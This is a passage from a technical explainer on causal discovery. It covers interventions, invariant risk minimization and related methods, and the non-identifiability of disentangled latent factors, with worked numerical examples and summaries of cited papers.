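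The test requires that each variable be left unrandomised in at least one experiment. Hauser and Bühlmann illustrate why with two variables. If a researcher randomises X1 in every experiment and finds it independent of X2, then X2 may cause X1 or the two may be unrelated. Passive data would distinguish these possibilities, as would an experiment that randomises only X2. When the condition holds, an experiment can split a Markov equivalence class but cannot merge two classes.

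### Imperfect interventions

Many real interventions are imperfect. In their ice cream example, Uhler and Zhang consider a sales promotion. People still buy more ice cream on sunny days, but the promotion raises sales without changing the weather, so sales cannot cause the weather. Yang, Katcoff and Uhler (2018) note in *Characterizing and Learning Equivalence Classes of Causal DAGs under Interventions* that even gene deletions intended as perfect interventions may fail in some cells.

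Yang and colleagues prove that imperfect interventions on known targets identify the same class of graphs as perfect ones if the researcher also has passive data. In their proof, they add each intervention to the graph as a node with arrows to its targets, then compare links and unshielded colliders in the usual way. An intervention on X2 therefore works like the additional causes W1 and W2 in the previous section. In stories A and C, it forms a collider at X2, intervention → X2 ← Y, so the label doesn't change. In story B, it starts a chain, intervention → X2 → Y, so the label can change.

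Suppose an intervention turns 60% of X2's zeros into ones, which raises the share of ones from 50% to 80%. In stories A and C, the label is still 1 in half of cases. In story B, it becomes 1 in 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 71% of cases. If the intervention changes only 10% of the zeros, the figure for story B is 53.5%, and the analyst needs more than 800 trials for the difference from 50% to reach two standard errors. The theorem is about unlimited data, so it does not address how many trials are needed.

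Some methods look for shifts in each variable's own distribution. According to Uhler and Zhang, these methods require an intervention to change the distribution of every variable downstream of it. The fair-coin experiment on X2 violates this condition in story B, because the label is 1 in half of cases with or without the intervention. Only the label's agreement with X2 shows the causal link. An unfair coin that sets X2 to 1 in 80% of trials would satisfy the condition.

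Without observational data, imperfect interventions can reveal less about causal order than perfect ones. Yang and colleagues give an example with two datasets, one from an imperfect intervention on X1 and the other from an imperfect intervention on X2. If X1 causes X2, the datasets differ both in the distribution of X1 and in how X2 depends on X1. A model in which X2 causes X1 can reproduce both datasets, because the distribution of X2 and the way X1 depends on X2 can also differ between them. Perfect interventions on each variable would reveal the direction, because X1 and X2 would stay dependent only when the intervention was on the cause.

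### Joint and unknown targets

Setting many variables at once saves experiments only if different experiments set different combinations. Yang and colleagues consider one experiment that sets a single variable and another that sets the remaining two together. In the running example, suppose the first sets X1 and the second sets X2 and the label. Story A can be told apart from the others because X1 affects the label in the first experiment. Stories B and C cannot be told apart because they differ only in the arrow between X2 and the label, and neither experiment sets one of these without the other. In *Beyond identifiability*, Lee, Jin and Aragam (2026) require that, for every pair of variables, each be set in some experiment that does not set the other. They use this condition even when the variables are hidden.

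Researchers may also not know which variables an intervention changed. Xu, Taeb and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-Integer Programming for Causal Discovery with Unknown Hard-Intervention Targets*, note that gene editing can affect unintended genes and that chemicals can act on more than their intended target. *Causal Network Learning from Multiple Interventions of Unknown Manipulated Targets* (2016) points out that such interventions may not help identify a graph that the same data would identify if the targets were known.

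In the running example, suppose X2 and the label agree in 85% of passive records but in 50% after some intervention, and each is still 1 half the time. The data fit two accounts equally well. If the intervention randomised X2, the label must have been causing X2, but if it randomised the label, X2 must have been causing the label.

Now suppose that after the intervention X2 is 1 in 80% of cases while the label stays at 50%. An intervention on the label alone can't explain this, but an intervention on X2 alone can, which again means that the label causes X2. An intervention that randomised both variables would fit as well, and then either variable could cause the other. Choosing the explanation with X2 as the only target requires a preference for fewer targets. *Differentiable Causal Discovery from Interventional Data (2020)* builds this preference into its identification theorem for unknown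 targets by using a score that deducts a penalty for each target. The theorem also assumes that one dataset is known to be free of interventions.

Xu and colleagues use similar penalties in a method for linear models with Gaussian noise. For each variable and each possible set of direct causes, the method tries different guesses about which experiments intervened on the variable. Under each guess, it fits one shared equation to the experiments that left the variable alone and a separate variance to each of the others. It then picks the loop-free combination of causes with the best total score. On simulated data, the solver proved that it had found the best-scoring graph in 126 of 180 runs, compared with 34 for a direct search over graphs and targets together. The best-scoring graph need not be the true one, and Xu and colleagues note that graphs from very different equivalence classes can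 have similar scores.

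## Telling causal from spurious predictors with and without environment labels

Site labels can distinguish story A from story B even when nobody can run an experiment. But many datasets lack environment labels, and researchers have proposed methods that try to work without them.

### A second story for any pooled data

Lin and colleagues prove that the ambiguity in the two-feature example is general. Whenever pooled data contain both causal and spurious features, some other process generates exactly the same data but makes at least one of the spurious features causal.

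Their proof constructs the second process. Applied to story A, it has three steps:

1. Draw X2 from its pooled distribution, which is a fair coin.
2. Draw the label from its pooled distribution given X2. The two match in 85% of records, so draw a random number between 0 and 1, copy X2 if the number is below 0.85, and take the opposite value otherwise.
3. Draw X1 from its pooled distribution given X2 and the label. It matches the label with probability 0.75, whatever the value of X2.

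By the chain rule, P(X2) × P(Y | X2) × P(X1 | Y, X2) equals the original joint distribution, so the new records have the same distribution as the old ones, even though X2 now causes the label. The result is story B, averaged over its two sites. The same steps work for continuous features, because we can convert a uniform random number into a draw from any distribution. If the label has several causes, the proof replaces one of them with the spurious features.

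The theorem puts no restrictions on the equations of the second process, so an analyst who accepts assumptions like LiNGAM's may still be able to rule that process out.

### A dataset and its mirror image

Lin and colleagues then tested several methods on images. Alongside Colored MNIST, which follows story A with colour as X2, they built a counterpart called MCOLOR that follows story B, so there the label copies the colour and the shape merely follows the label. In both test sets, the spurious feature matches the label in only 10% of cases. The test accuracies were:

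| Method | Uses site labels | Colored MNIST (shape is causal) | MCOLOR (colour is causal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| Learning from failures | No | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| EIIL | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |
| Ordinary training on the causal feature alone | No | 72.1% | 85.0% |

Ordinary training relies on colour in both datasets because colour has the higher training accuracy. Learning from failures, which concentrates on examples that a simple network gets wrong, also does much better when colour is causal. EIIL does much better when colour is spurious. Only IRM (invariant risk minimization), which receives the site labels, does reasonably well on both datasets. The last row is a benchmark that can be reached only by already knowing the causal feature.

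*Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel, 2021) introduces a method called EIIL. It first trains a reference model in the ordinary way. It then divides the training examples into two groups so that the relation between the model's output and the label differs as much as possible between them. Finally, it uses these groups as the environments for a method such as IRM.

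If the reference model follows X2, the most extreme division puts the records where X2 matches the label in one group and the rest in the other. X1 matches the label in 63.75/85 = 75% of the first group and 11.25/15 = 75% of the second, so EIIL treats X1 as the stable feature. This calculation uses only the pooled table, so EIIL gives the same answer in both stories, which is right in story A and wrong in story B. If the reference model had followed X1 instead, EIIL would have chosen X2, which matches the label in 85% of both groups.

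Creager and colleagues acknowledge this dependence. They show theoretically that EIIL finds the most informative groups if the reference model relies only on the spurious feature.

### What confidence scores can't distinguish

A training procedure turns data and random numbers into a model. Stories A and B produce the same distribution of pooled data, so they also produce the same distribution of trained models and of any score computed from those models and data. Such scores include a model's confidence, its accuracy on held-out records from the same pool, and the disagreement within an ensemble (a group of models trained separately on the same task). No threshold on such a score can separate the two stories. An analyst who gives story A a 60% chance before seeing the pooled records should still give it 60% afterward, however many records there are.

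Such scores can show that two features point to different labels. If some members of an ensemble rely on X1 and others on X2, they will disagree on the 32.5% of records where the features conflict, and a cautious user could send those cases to a person. But the disagreement doesn't show which members are right. When the features conflict in training, X2 is right 65% of the time, so a calibrated model will follow X2 with 65% confidence. If the spurious feature matches the label in only 10% of cases in deployment, X2 will be right in about 4% of conflicts in story A and 98% in story B.

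Unlabelled records from deployment may not show which story is right either. If X1 and X2 suddenly match in only 30% of new records, something has changed, but that figure fits story A if X2 now matches the label in 10% of cases and story B if X1 now matches it in about 21%.

### Invariant causal prediction

Environment labels help only if a method uses them to look for stability. Choosing the rule that does best at its worst site, for example, isn't enough. In story A, this criterion selects X2, which is right in at least 80% of cases at each site, over X1, which is right in only 75%. Arjovsky and colleagues show that minimising the worst error across environments amounts to ordinary training with different weights on the environments.

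Invariant causal prediction, which Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen introduced in 2016, tests stability directly. It assumes that the label's own equation stays the same in every environment. As Arjovsky and colleagues describe it, the method works as follows:

1. Choose a set of candidate features.
2. Fit a separate prediction of the label from those features in each environment.
3. Reject the set if the prediction errors have different distributions in different environments.
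4. Repeat this for every other set.

In the running example there are four sets to try:

| Features used | Story A | Story B |
|---|---|---|
| None | Passes | Passes |
| X1 | Passes (75% at both sites) | Fails (80% and 70%) |
| X2 | Fails (80% and 90%) | Passes (85% at both sites) |
| Both | Fails | Fails |

The most predictive set that passes is X1 in story A and X2 in story B, so the site labels distinguish the two stories. The empty set also passes, because half the labels are 1 at each site. An analyst who accepted only features that belong to every passing set would therefore accept none. In simulations by Arjovsky and colleagues, invariant causal prediction likewise tended to reject most of the candidates, including true causes.

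The number of sets doubles with each extra feature, so 20 features give more than a million. The method also requires meaningful measured variables, which pixels are not. It can also reject a true cause if the label's noise variance changes between sites. If the variance is 10 at one site and 20 at the other, the errors have different spreads even when the prediction rule is correct at both.

### Invariant risk minimization

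IRM replaces the search over sets with training, so it can work on images. The model combines a representation Φ of the input with a classifier w that makes predictions from it. Training minimises the total error over the environments, but only among representations for which a single w is the best classifier in every environment. If Φ keeps the colour of the digits in Colored MNIST, the best w will differ between environments, so Φ has to discard the colour.

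Checking that w is best everywhere requires a separate optimisation for each environment, which is slow. Arjovsky and colleagues' practical version fixes w at the number 1 and minimises

Σₑ [ Rₑ(Φ) + λ · (slope of Rₑ(w·Φ) with respect to w, at w = 1)² ]

where Rₑ is the average error in environment e and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A slope of zero means that no small stretching or shrinking of the model's outputs would reduce the error in that environment.

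For the running example, we code all values as −1 and 1 and use half the squared error. If the model outputs b·X2, the slope is b² − b·c, where c is the average of X2 times the label. In story A, c is 0.6 at the first site and 0.8 at the second. Apart from b = 0, the slope is zero only at b = 0.6 for the first site and b = 0.8 for the second, so no nonzero b works at both. For X1, c is 0.5 at both sites, so b = 0.5 works at both and IRM predicts 0.5 times X1. In story B, c is 0.7 at both sites for X2 but 0.6 and 0.4 for X1, so IRM predicts 0.7 times X2.

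### Stable features that are not causes

The table at each site is the same in story A, in story C, where the label causes both features, and in the version where a hidden coin drives both X1 and the label. IRM therefore returns half of X1 in all three cases, so the feature it finds is stable but may or may not be a cause.

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, make the same point about their own model. They generate the label first, then draw the stable features from a distribution whose mean depends on the label. But the log-odds of the label are a linear function of those features, so the same data also fit a model in which the features cause the label.

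Arjovsky and colleagues, however, state that a predictor is stable across all environments exactly when it uses only the label's direct causes. The two claims are compatible because "all environments" includes some that change the equation for X1, while the two sites in the example leave that equation unchanged.

Suppose there is a third site where X1 is 1 in 90% of records, and the label still matches X1 three quarters of the time for either value of X1. In story A, only the equation for X1 has changed. Story C needs two coordinated changes to produce the same numbers. The label must now be 1 in 70% of records, and X1 must match the label 96% of the time when the label is 1 but only 25% of the time when it is 0. An analyst who assumes that equations change independently of one another would find story A far more plausible. Environments can therefore provide evidence about causes, but only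 under that assumption and only if they disturb the candidate cause.

### How many environments are needed

Two sites are enough in the running example because only one feature varies. With more varying features, a combination of them can look stable by accident. Suppose two measurements each equal the label (−1 or 1) times some strength, plus independent noise of variance 1. At the first site the strengths are 1 and 2, and at the second they are 2 and 1. Neither measurement is stable, but their sum has a strength of 3 at both sites, so IRM will use it. At a new site where both strengths are −1, the sum predicts the wrong label. A third training site with strengths of 1 and 1 would have exposed the problem, because the sum has a strength of only 2 there and no other combination is stable across all three.

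Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that, for linear mixtures of stable and varying features, IRM finds the right predictor if there are more environments than varying features, apart from degenerate cases. If there are as many or fewer, some predictor that uses varying features satisfies IRM's constraint and has a lower training error than the right one, even with unlimited samples from each environment.

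Arjovsky and colleagues' earlier guarantee needs slightly more environments, about 111 for 10 stable and 100 varying features, compared with 101 under the newer result. Rosenfeld and colleagues expect real image datasets to have far fewer environments than this. Arjovsky and colleagues acknowledge that the requirement is pessimistic and report that two environments were often enough in practice. They suspect that in those problems only the causal features could produce the same prediction rule in both environments.

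### Failures of the practical method

IRM's constraint requires the average label, for each value of the representation, to be the same in every environment. The practical penalty checks only that one slope is zero in each environment. Kamath and colleagues found a simple case where this difference matters. X1 matches the label 90% of the time in both environments, while X2 matches it 80% of the time in one and 75% in the other. The correct stable predictor outputs 0.8 times X1. But the slopes are also zero for a predictor that outputs 0.96 when both features are 1 and 0.29 when X1 is 1 and X2 is −1. Flipping the signs of both features flips the sign of this predictor's output.

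This second predictor has the lower training error, so the practical method prefers it. When X2's match rate falls to 10%, these are the losses:

| Predictor | Loss after the shift |
|---|---|
| Right stable predictor | 0.18 |
| Ordinary training | 0.28 |
| Practical form of IRM | 0.38 |

All three predict the same labels, so only their confidence suffers. More sites of the same kind would not help, because for any fixed predictor the slope is a linear function of X2's match rate. If the slope is zero at two different rates, it is zero at all of them. With squared error, this kind of false solution exists only if the stable feature matches the label in more than about 85.4% of cases. Story B's rate of 85% is just below that threshold, so it has no such solution.

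Rosenfeld and colleagues show a more serious failure when the features are mixed nonlinearly. They construct a predictor that behaves like the right predictor on inputs typical of the training environments and like an ordinarily trained one on all others. The share of training inputs outside the typical region shrinks exponentially with the number of varying features, so the penalty is almost zero and an analyst would need exponentially many samples to notice the difference. In a sufficiently different environment, nearly all inputs fall outside that region and the predictor relies on the varying features. If the relation between those features and the label has reversed strongly enough, the predictor is wrong about 97.5% of the time or more.

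This proves that IRM's objective allows such a predictor, but it doesn't show that training would find it. Kamath and colleagues note that the construction needs training environments that barely overlap. Creager and colleagues cite an empirical comparison by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz in which neither IRM nor similar methods consistently beat ordinary training on image tasks once the researchers selected models carefully and fairly.

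### Diversity and computing time

More environments don't help if they are nearly identical. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, measure diversity by a number γ, which is roughly the largest difference between environments in the expected value of any spurious feature, given the stable ones. They study a model in which each spurious feature equals the label times a strength that depends on the environment, plus noise. If the strengths are the same everywhere, even unlimited data can't identify the stable features. Otherwise, the number of samples needed per environment is proportional to

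k(d − k) / (|E| γ²)

where d is the total number of dimensions, k the number of stable ones and |E| the number of environments. Halving the diversity therefore quadruples the samples needed.

The formula assumes that the environments vary every spurious direction, since a large change in one feature can't be used to learn about another. Zhou and colleagues guarantee identification with at least d − k + 1 environments that differ enough, the same number as in Rosenfeld and colleagues' theorem.

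In their simulations, raising γ from 0.1 to 0.6 increased the share of stable features that the method selected correctly from 20% to 100%. Increasing the number of samples from 200 to 2,000 raised it from 70% to 100%. Their results on photographs are weaker evidence. For CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, the "high diversity" setting removed the shared spurious correlation instead of varying it between environments. Worst-group accuracy rose from 82% to 90% with IRM, but it rose more with ordinary training, from 76% to 89%.

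Zhou and colleagues also ask whether an algorithm could find the stable features in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, even when the data identify them. They construct problems in which the label depends on one hidden combination of a few features among many, while an extra spurious feature tracks the label more closely in some environments than in others. An exhaustive search finds the hidden combination from a moderate number of samples. Any polynomial-time algorithm that did the same would also solve a search problem that they assume to be hard. Two environments are enough to produce this difficulty.

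The result depends on that assumption, which nobody has proved. The planted clique problem, finding a hidden group of mutually connected points in a random network, motivates the assumption, but Zhou and colleagues say the assumption doesn't follow directly from known results about that problem. The result also concerns the worst case, and they list several kinds of structure that make fast methods work, such as spurious features whose correlation with the label visibly changes between environments.

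A smaller gap also appears in their simulations. The best fast method needed up to 27 times as many samples as exhaustive search to reach the same accuracy. Exhaustive search has only 4,845 sets to check when 4 of 20 features are stable, but it would have about 10⁴² when 40 of 200 are.

### Side information in place of labels

An analyst without environment labels may still have the date, location or other details of each record. Lin and colleagues' own method, ZIN, uses such side information, which they call Z. It divides the records into environments on the basis of Z alone, looking for the division that makes the chosen features' relation to the label vary most. At the same time, it trains a predictor to have low error and to vary little across that division. Under some technical assumptions, ZIN identifies the causal features if two conditions hold:

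- Once we know the causal features, Z tells us nothing more about the label.
- For every spurious feature, some division based on Z changes its relation to the label.

Lin and colleagues prove that the method can fail if either condition is false.

In story A, the site itself satisfies both conditions. Given X1, the remaining uncertainty about the label is 0.811 bits, whether or not we know the site. Given X2, it is 0.610 bits without the site and 0.595 with it. ZIN scores each set of features by the remaining uncertainty plus λ times the reduction from knowing the environment, and lower scores are better. Because the reductions are small, λ has to exceed about 24 before X1 alone scores better than both features together.

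The first condition excludes side information that is a direct cause or effect of the label. It also excludes methods that can group records freely by their features and labels, as EIIL does. Such a method could put all records with label 1 in one group and the rest in the other, and then even a causal feature would relate to the label differently in each group. Random grouping has the opposite problem, because the groups are all alike.

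ZIN did well in tests where the side information was suitable. In one simulation, a causal feature matched the label 90% of the time, while a spurious feature's match rate fell from 99.9% to 70% halfway through the period. Accuracy in the worst test environment was as follows:

| Method | Information about environments | Worst-case accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| IRM | True periods | 85.5% |
| ZIN | Time of each record | 85.4% |
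| Ordinary training | None | 57.3% |
| EIIL | None | 16.8% |

Lin and colleagues trained models to predict house prices using houses built up to 1950, then tested them on newer ones. ZIN, which used the year of construction, had a worst-case squared error of 0.48, compared with 0.67 for ordinary training. IRM, which used five ten-year periods as hand-made environments, had an error of 0.68, no better than ordinary training.

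The satellite data task was to classify land cover in Africa after training on other continents. ZIN scored 66.1% with location as Z and 62.5% with climate, compared with 58.3% for ordinary training. Lin and colleagues attribute the lower score with climate to a violation of the first condition, because climate helps to predict land cover. Choosing Z therefore requires some knowledge of how the data arose.

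### When label-free methods are right

The impossibility theorem shows that no method can find the causal features from pooled data in every case, but it doesn't show that cases like story A and story B are equally common. In photographs of animals, a network often learns the background more easily than the animal's shape, so a method that treats whatever ordinary training learns first as suspect may usually be right. Lin and colleagues themselves believe that assumptions of this kind explain why label-free methods have done well in practice.

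In the Waterbirds dataset, most waterbirds appear against water and most land birds against land. EIIL's inferred groups mostly separated birds in their usual surroundings from birds in unusual ones. Creager and colleagues report that using these groups raised accuracy on the group where the model did worst by 18% relative to ordinary training. In Lin and colleagues' satellite test, EIIL reached 64.8%, better than ZIN with climate data.

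Creager and colleagues add that environment labels may be hard to obtain, unavailable for privacy reasons, or not very informative. In Colored MNIST, the rate at which colour matches the label differs by only 10 percentage points between the two sites. EIIL's ideal groups would differ by 100 points, which may be why EIIL scored slightly higher than IRM on that dataset without seeing the site labels.

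The same assumption did badly on house prices, where EIIL's worst-case error was 1.39, about twice that of ordinary training. Some related methods use a small set of examples in which people have marked the spurious feature. Lin and colleagues mention one that gives more weight to the training examples an ordinary model gets wrong and uses the marked examples to tune its settings. In the running example, a few hundred records with known sites could serve a similar purpose, since they would show which feature, X1 or X2, had the match rate that changed.

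## Why passive data cannot recover hidden factors without extra assumptions

The methods so far start from candidate causes that have already been measured. In images, the candidates are hidden factors such as an object's position, which an analyst has to recover from the pixels before asking whether they cause the label. Without further assumptions, infinitely many sets of factors fit passive data, even if the true factors are independent.

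### The impossibility theorem

A mixing function m maps the hidden factors z = (z₁, …, z_d) to an image x = m(z). The aim is to learn a disentangled representation of these factors.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved a theorem about this model. Suppose there are at least two factors and they are independent, so that their joint density is a product, p(z) = p(z₁) · … · p(z_d). Then there are infinitely many one-to-one maps f, from the possible values of z onto themselves, with both of these properties:

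- f(z) has the same distribution as z.
- Every coordinate of f(z) depends on every factor, meaning that ∂fᵢ/∂zⱼ is nonzero for all i and j at almost every point.

For any such f, we can treat ẑ = f(z) as the hidden factors, with the mixing function x = m(f⁻¹(ẑ)). This second model produces the same images as the first with the same probabilities. A representation that is disentangled for z is entangled for ẑ, so an algorithm that receives only images, however many, will fail for at least one of them. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), by the same group, contrasts this with supervised learning, where even a simple nearest-neighbour classifier converges on the right answer as the number of labelled examples grows.

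The theorem allows arbitrary mixing functions, so it leaves open whether a method could succeed on real images, where the mixing function may have structure that the method can exploit. The theorem also covers only independent factors that have a density, although Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result for dependent factors.

### A rotation that leaves the data unchanged

Imagine photographs of a desk lamp that differ only in the lamp's position z₁ and its brightness z₂. Let both be independent Gaussian variables with mean 0 and variance 1. Their joint density depends only on z₁² + z₂², so its contours are circles. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives two new variables:

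a = (z₁ − z₂)/√2, b = (z₁ + z₂)/√2

Each has variance ½ + ½ = 1, and their covariance is ½ − ½ = 0. They are jointly Gaussian, so they are also independent and have exactly the same distribution as the original pair. Position and brightness are easy to recover from them:

z₁ = (a + b)/√2, z₂ = (b − a)/√2

A program that draws the photographs from a and b can first convert them to position and brightness, then proceed as before. Its photographs will have the same distribution as those drawn directly from position and brightness. But raising a by one unit while b stays fixed moves the lamp by 0.71 units and dims it by 0.71 units.

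Together a and b contain all the information in the original factors, so a classifier that uses both loses no accuracy on similar photographs. But if an analyst decides that brightness is spurious and deletes a to remove it, the remaining coordinate b still has a correlation of 0.71 with brightness and accounts for only half the variance in position.

Statisticians have known for decades that factor analysis, where the mixing is linear, has the same problem. A Gaussian distribution is fully described by its means and covariances. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, point out that ten measurements have only 55 distinct variances and covariances, too few to determine the 100 unknown entries of a ten-by-ten mixing matrix.

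### Factors that are not Gaussian

For most other distributions, rotating the axes makes the new coordinates dependent. If position and brightness are uniform, their joint distribution fills a square, and rotation turns the square into a diamond. When b is at its maximum, a can only take its middle value, so a and b are dependent and an analyst could detect the rotation.

Locatello and colleagues get around this by converting the factors to Gaussian ones first:

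1. Replace each factor by its percentile, which is uniform between 0 and 1.
2. Replace each percentile by the standard Gaussian value at that percentile.
3. Rotate the Gaussian values.
4. Convert each rotated value back to a percentile, and then to the value at that percentile of the original factor's distribution.

For two factors that are uniform between 0 and 1, the steps work out as follows:

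| Original factors | Gaussian values | After 45-degree rotation | Converted back |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.50, 0.50) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0.50, 0.50) |
| (0.84, 0.50) | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) | (0.76, 0.76) |

Only the first original factor differs between the rows, but both new factors change. The new factors are still independent and uniform, because the rotation preserves the Gaussian distribution and the other steps treat each coordinate separately. Any rotation angle that isn't a multiple of 90 degrees gives another solution, so there are infinitely many.

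This failure was known long before 2019 in research on independent component analysis (ICA), which tries to recover independent sources from mixtures of them. Hyvärinen and colleagues trace it to a construction that Georges Darmois published in the early 1950s. For example, we can replace each person's weight with its percentile among people of the same height. This percentile is uniformly distributed at every height, so it is independent of height. Height and the percentile could therefore be taken for the independent sources of the data. But the same construction works if we start with weight, or with almost any combination of height and weight, so independence alone can't determine which sources are right.

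Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1998), in *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis*, showed that the problem always has infinitely many solutions if the mixing function is unrestricted. Their 1999 journal paper is the standard reference for the result. Locatello and colleagues acknowledge this earlier work and describe their main contribution as explicitly constructing factors that are completely mixed with one another.

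### Factors that cause one another

Hidden factors often affect each other, which makes them harder to recover. Suppose street lamps have light sensors and shine more brightly under heavy cloud. Let V₁ be the cloud cover and V₂ the brightness of the lamps, with independent noise terms U₁ and U₂:

V₁ = U₁, V₂ = V₁ + U₂

A photograph of the street is x = m(V₁, V₂). Substituting the equations for V₁ and V₂ gives x = m(U₁, U₁ + U₂), which depends only on U₁ and U₂. A model whose hidden factors are U₁ and U₂, with no arrow between them, therefore explains the photographs as well as the true model does. *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues, 2023) calls this the "spurious ICA solution". A method that looks for independent factors would select it over the true model, because cloud cover and lamp brightness are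 correlated while the noise terms U₁ and U₂ are not.

The two models represent interventions differently. If an engineer fixes the lamps at brightness c, she replaces the equation for V₂ and leaves cloud cover alone. To describe this with the noise terms, we would have to set U₂ to c − U₁, which makes two supposedly unrelated factors dependent. The second model has no single factor that corresponds to what the engineer changed.

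Passive data don't reliably recover even the noise terms, because these are independent sources behind an unrestricted mixing function, so the earlier constructions apply to them. Even if the analyst knew the true values of V₁ and V₂, the graphs V₁ → V₂ and V₂ → V₁ would still be Markov equivalent. As von Kügelgen and colleagues point out, the analyst has to identify both the factors and the arrows between them, and both are ambiguous.

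### The 2019 experiment

Locatello and colleagues also tested whether the leading methods of the time could find the factors in practice. All six were versions of the variational autoencoder, in which one neural network, the encoder, compresses an image to a few numbers and another, the decoder, reconstructs the image from them. Each method adds a penalty meant to encourage disentanglement, for example by discouraging dependence between those numbers.

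They trained every method on seven image datasets with known factors, using six penalty strengths and 50 random seeds, for a total of 12,600 models. They scored the models with six measures of disentanglement. One measure fixes a single factor across a batch of images, finds the coordinate that varies least, and checks how well that coordinate predicts which factor was fixed.

On average, the method explained 37% of the variance in scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the remaining 41%. The seed and penalty strength together therefore mattered more than the method, and a run with a poor setting often outscored one with a good setting because it had a luckier seed.

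This would be less of a problem if users could recognise the good runs. But all six measures require the true factors or labels for them, which a user of unsupervised learning doesn't have. Quantities available without labels, such as the reconstruction error, had no consistent relation to disentanglement. Locatello and colleagues also tried choosing the method's settings on labelled data and reusing them elsewhere. The table shows how often the resulting model did at least as well as one picked at random:

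| Measure used to judge the result | Same dataset | Different dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Same as in the choice of settings | 80.7% | 59.3% |
| Different | 62.6% | 54.9% |

Random choice would give about 50%, so most of the benefit disappeared on a new dataset.

For each coordinate, an encoder outputs the mean and spread of a distribution. The methods applied their penalties to random samples from these distributions, and stronger penalties generally made the samples less correlated. But users normally take the means as the representation, and for most methods the means became more correlated. Higher disentanglement scores also did not reliably reduce the number of labelled examples that a later classifier needed.

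The theorem allows for success on datasets with helpful structure, so it did not predict these results. The experiment shows that the inductive biases of these six methods were not enough on these datasets. All the models had the same network architecture and ten coordinates, and the images were simple. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) extends the study to more than 14,000 models and eight datasets, with the same conclusions.

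### Linear mixing

Passive data can identify hidden factors if the analyst rules out enough mixing functions or factor distributions beforehand. Some of these assumptions are enough without the side information, paired views or interventions on the hidden factors that researchers have also used. As with LiNGAM's assumptions, passive data may contradict these assumptions but can't confirm them in general. If a model with continuous, independent factors fits the data, the impossibility theorem implies that another model with entangled factors fits equally well.

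The oldest such assumption is that each measurement is a weighted sum of independent sources, at most one of which is Gaussian. Hyvärinen and colleagues give a short proof that the data then determine the sources up to order, scale and sign. For two sources s₁ and s₂, it goes as follows. First rescale the measurements so that they are uncorrelated and have variance 1, which leaves only a rotation (and possibly a reflection) to find. Suppose that a rotation of the sources by some angle θ also gives independent components. The log density of those components is then a sum of one function for each, so its mixed second derivative is zero. Writing h₁ and h₂ for the log densities of the sources, this means that

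sin θ · cos θ · [h₁″(s₁) − h₂″(s₂)] = 0

for all values of s₁ and s₂. One possibility is that θ is a multiple of 90 degrees, which only swaps the sources or changes their signs. Otherwise h₁″ and h₂″ must equal the same constant. A log density with a constant second derivative is a parabola, so both sources would have to be Gaussian.

Intuitively, this works because sums of independent variables tend to be closer to Gaussian than the variables themselves. An algorithm can therefore find the sources by looking for the least Gaussian combinations of the measurements.

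An analyst can check the assumption that independent sources were mixed linearly by testing whether the recovered sources are independent. If even the best linear unmixing leaves them dependent, the mixing is nonlinear or the sources were never independent. If two of them look Gaussian, the data cannot determine the rotation between them.

Linear mixing is false for an object's position in an image. The average of two photographs, one with a lamp on the left and one with it on the right, shows two faint lamps, whereas linear mixing would produce one lamp in the middle.

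Linear ICA also fails to recover factors that cause one another. In the street example, linear mixing would make every measurement a weighted sum of U₁ and U₂, so ICA would return the noise terms. LiNGAM can find causal arrows with the same mathematics because it starts from direct measurements of the causal variables.

### Piecewise-linear decoders with clustered factors

*Identifiability of deep generative models without auxiliary information* (Kivva, Rajendran and colleagues, 2022) allows much more complicated mixing. The decoder can be any piecewise-linear function, such as a neural network with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. The paper assumes that the factors follow a mixture of Gaussian clusters, but the analyst needn't know how many clusters there are or which one each image belongs to.

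If the decoder satisfies a weak condition against folding different factor values onto the same image, the data determine the distribution of the factors up to a linear transformation and a shift. If the decoder is also continuous and one-to-one, the data also determine the decoder itself to the same extent. With only one Gaussian cluster, as in a standard variational autoencoder, the rotation problem remains.

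To recover the individual factors, the factors must also be independent within each cluster, and there must be two clusters between which each factor's variance changes by a different ratio. Suppose the variances of position and brightness are 1 and 1 in the first cluster and 4 and 9 in the second. A 45-degree rotation leaves the factors uncorrelated in the first cluster but creates a covariance of (4 − 9)/2 = −2.5 in the second, so the rotated factors are not independent there. If the variances in the second cluster were 4 and 4, the rotated factors would be uncorrelated in both clusters, and the data could not distinguish them from the original ones.

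Kivva and colleagues also show that identifiability can fail without their assumptions. Suppose there is one factor, the decoder outputs its absolute value, and all clusters have the same spread and size. Clusters centred at −2, −1 and 3 then give the same data as clusters centred at −2, 1 and 3, but no shift or change of scale turns one set into the other. Identifiability also fails if the decoder is unrestricted, or if the factors can have any distribution.

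In 50 small simulated examples that could be solved almost exactly, the true model was always the unique best fit. A clustered autoencoder was also trained ten times on MNIST. The factors learned in different runs scored about 0.7 on the "strong" version of a correlation measure and above 0.9 on the "weak" version, so the results are fairly stable from run to run. This is weaker evidence that the factors are correct, because all ten runs shared the same assumptions and could have converged on the same wrong factors.

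Passive data can hardly ever rule out the basic assumptions, since models of this kind can approximate any distribution with enough clusters or linear pieces. A good fit is therefore no evidence that the real mixing function is piecewise linear. The extra conditions are easier to check. If factors are correlated within the fitted clusters, or if equally good fits differ by more than the order, scale and zero point of the factors, something in the model or the training is wrong. Knowledge of how the images were produced could also rule out the assumptions. Kivva and colleagues warn that a piecewise-linear function may not describe real problems accurately, even if the networks people use are piecewise linear.

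### Sparse mixing

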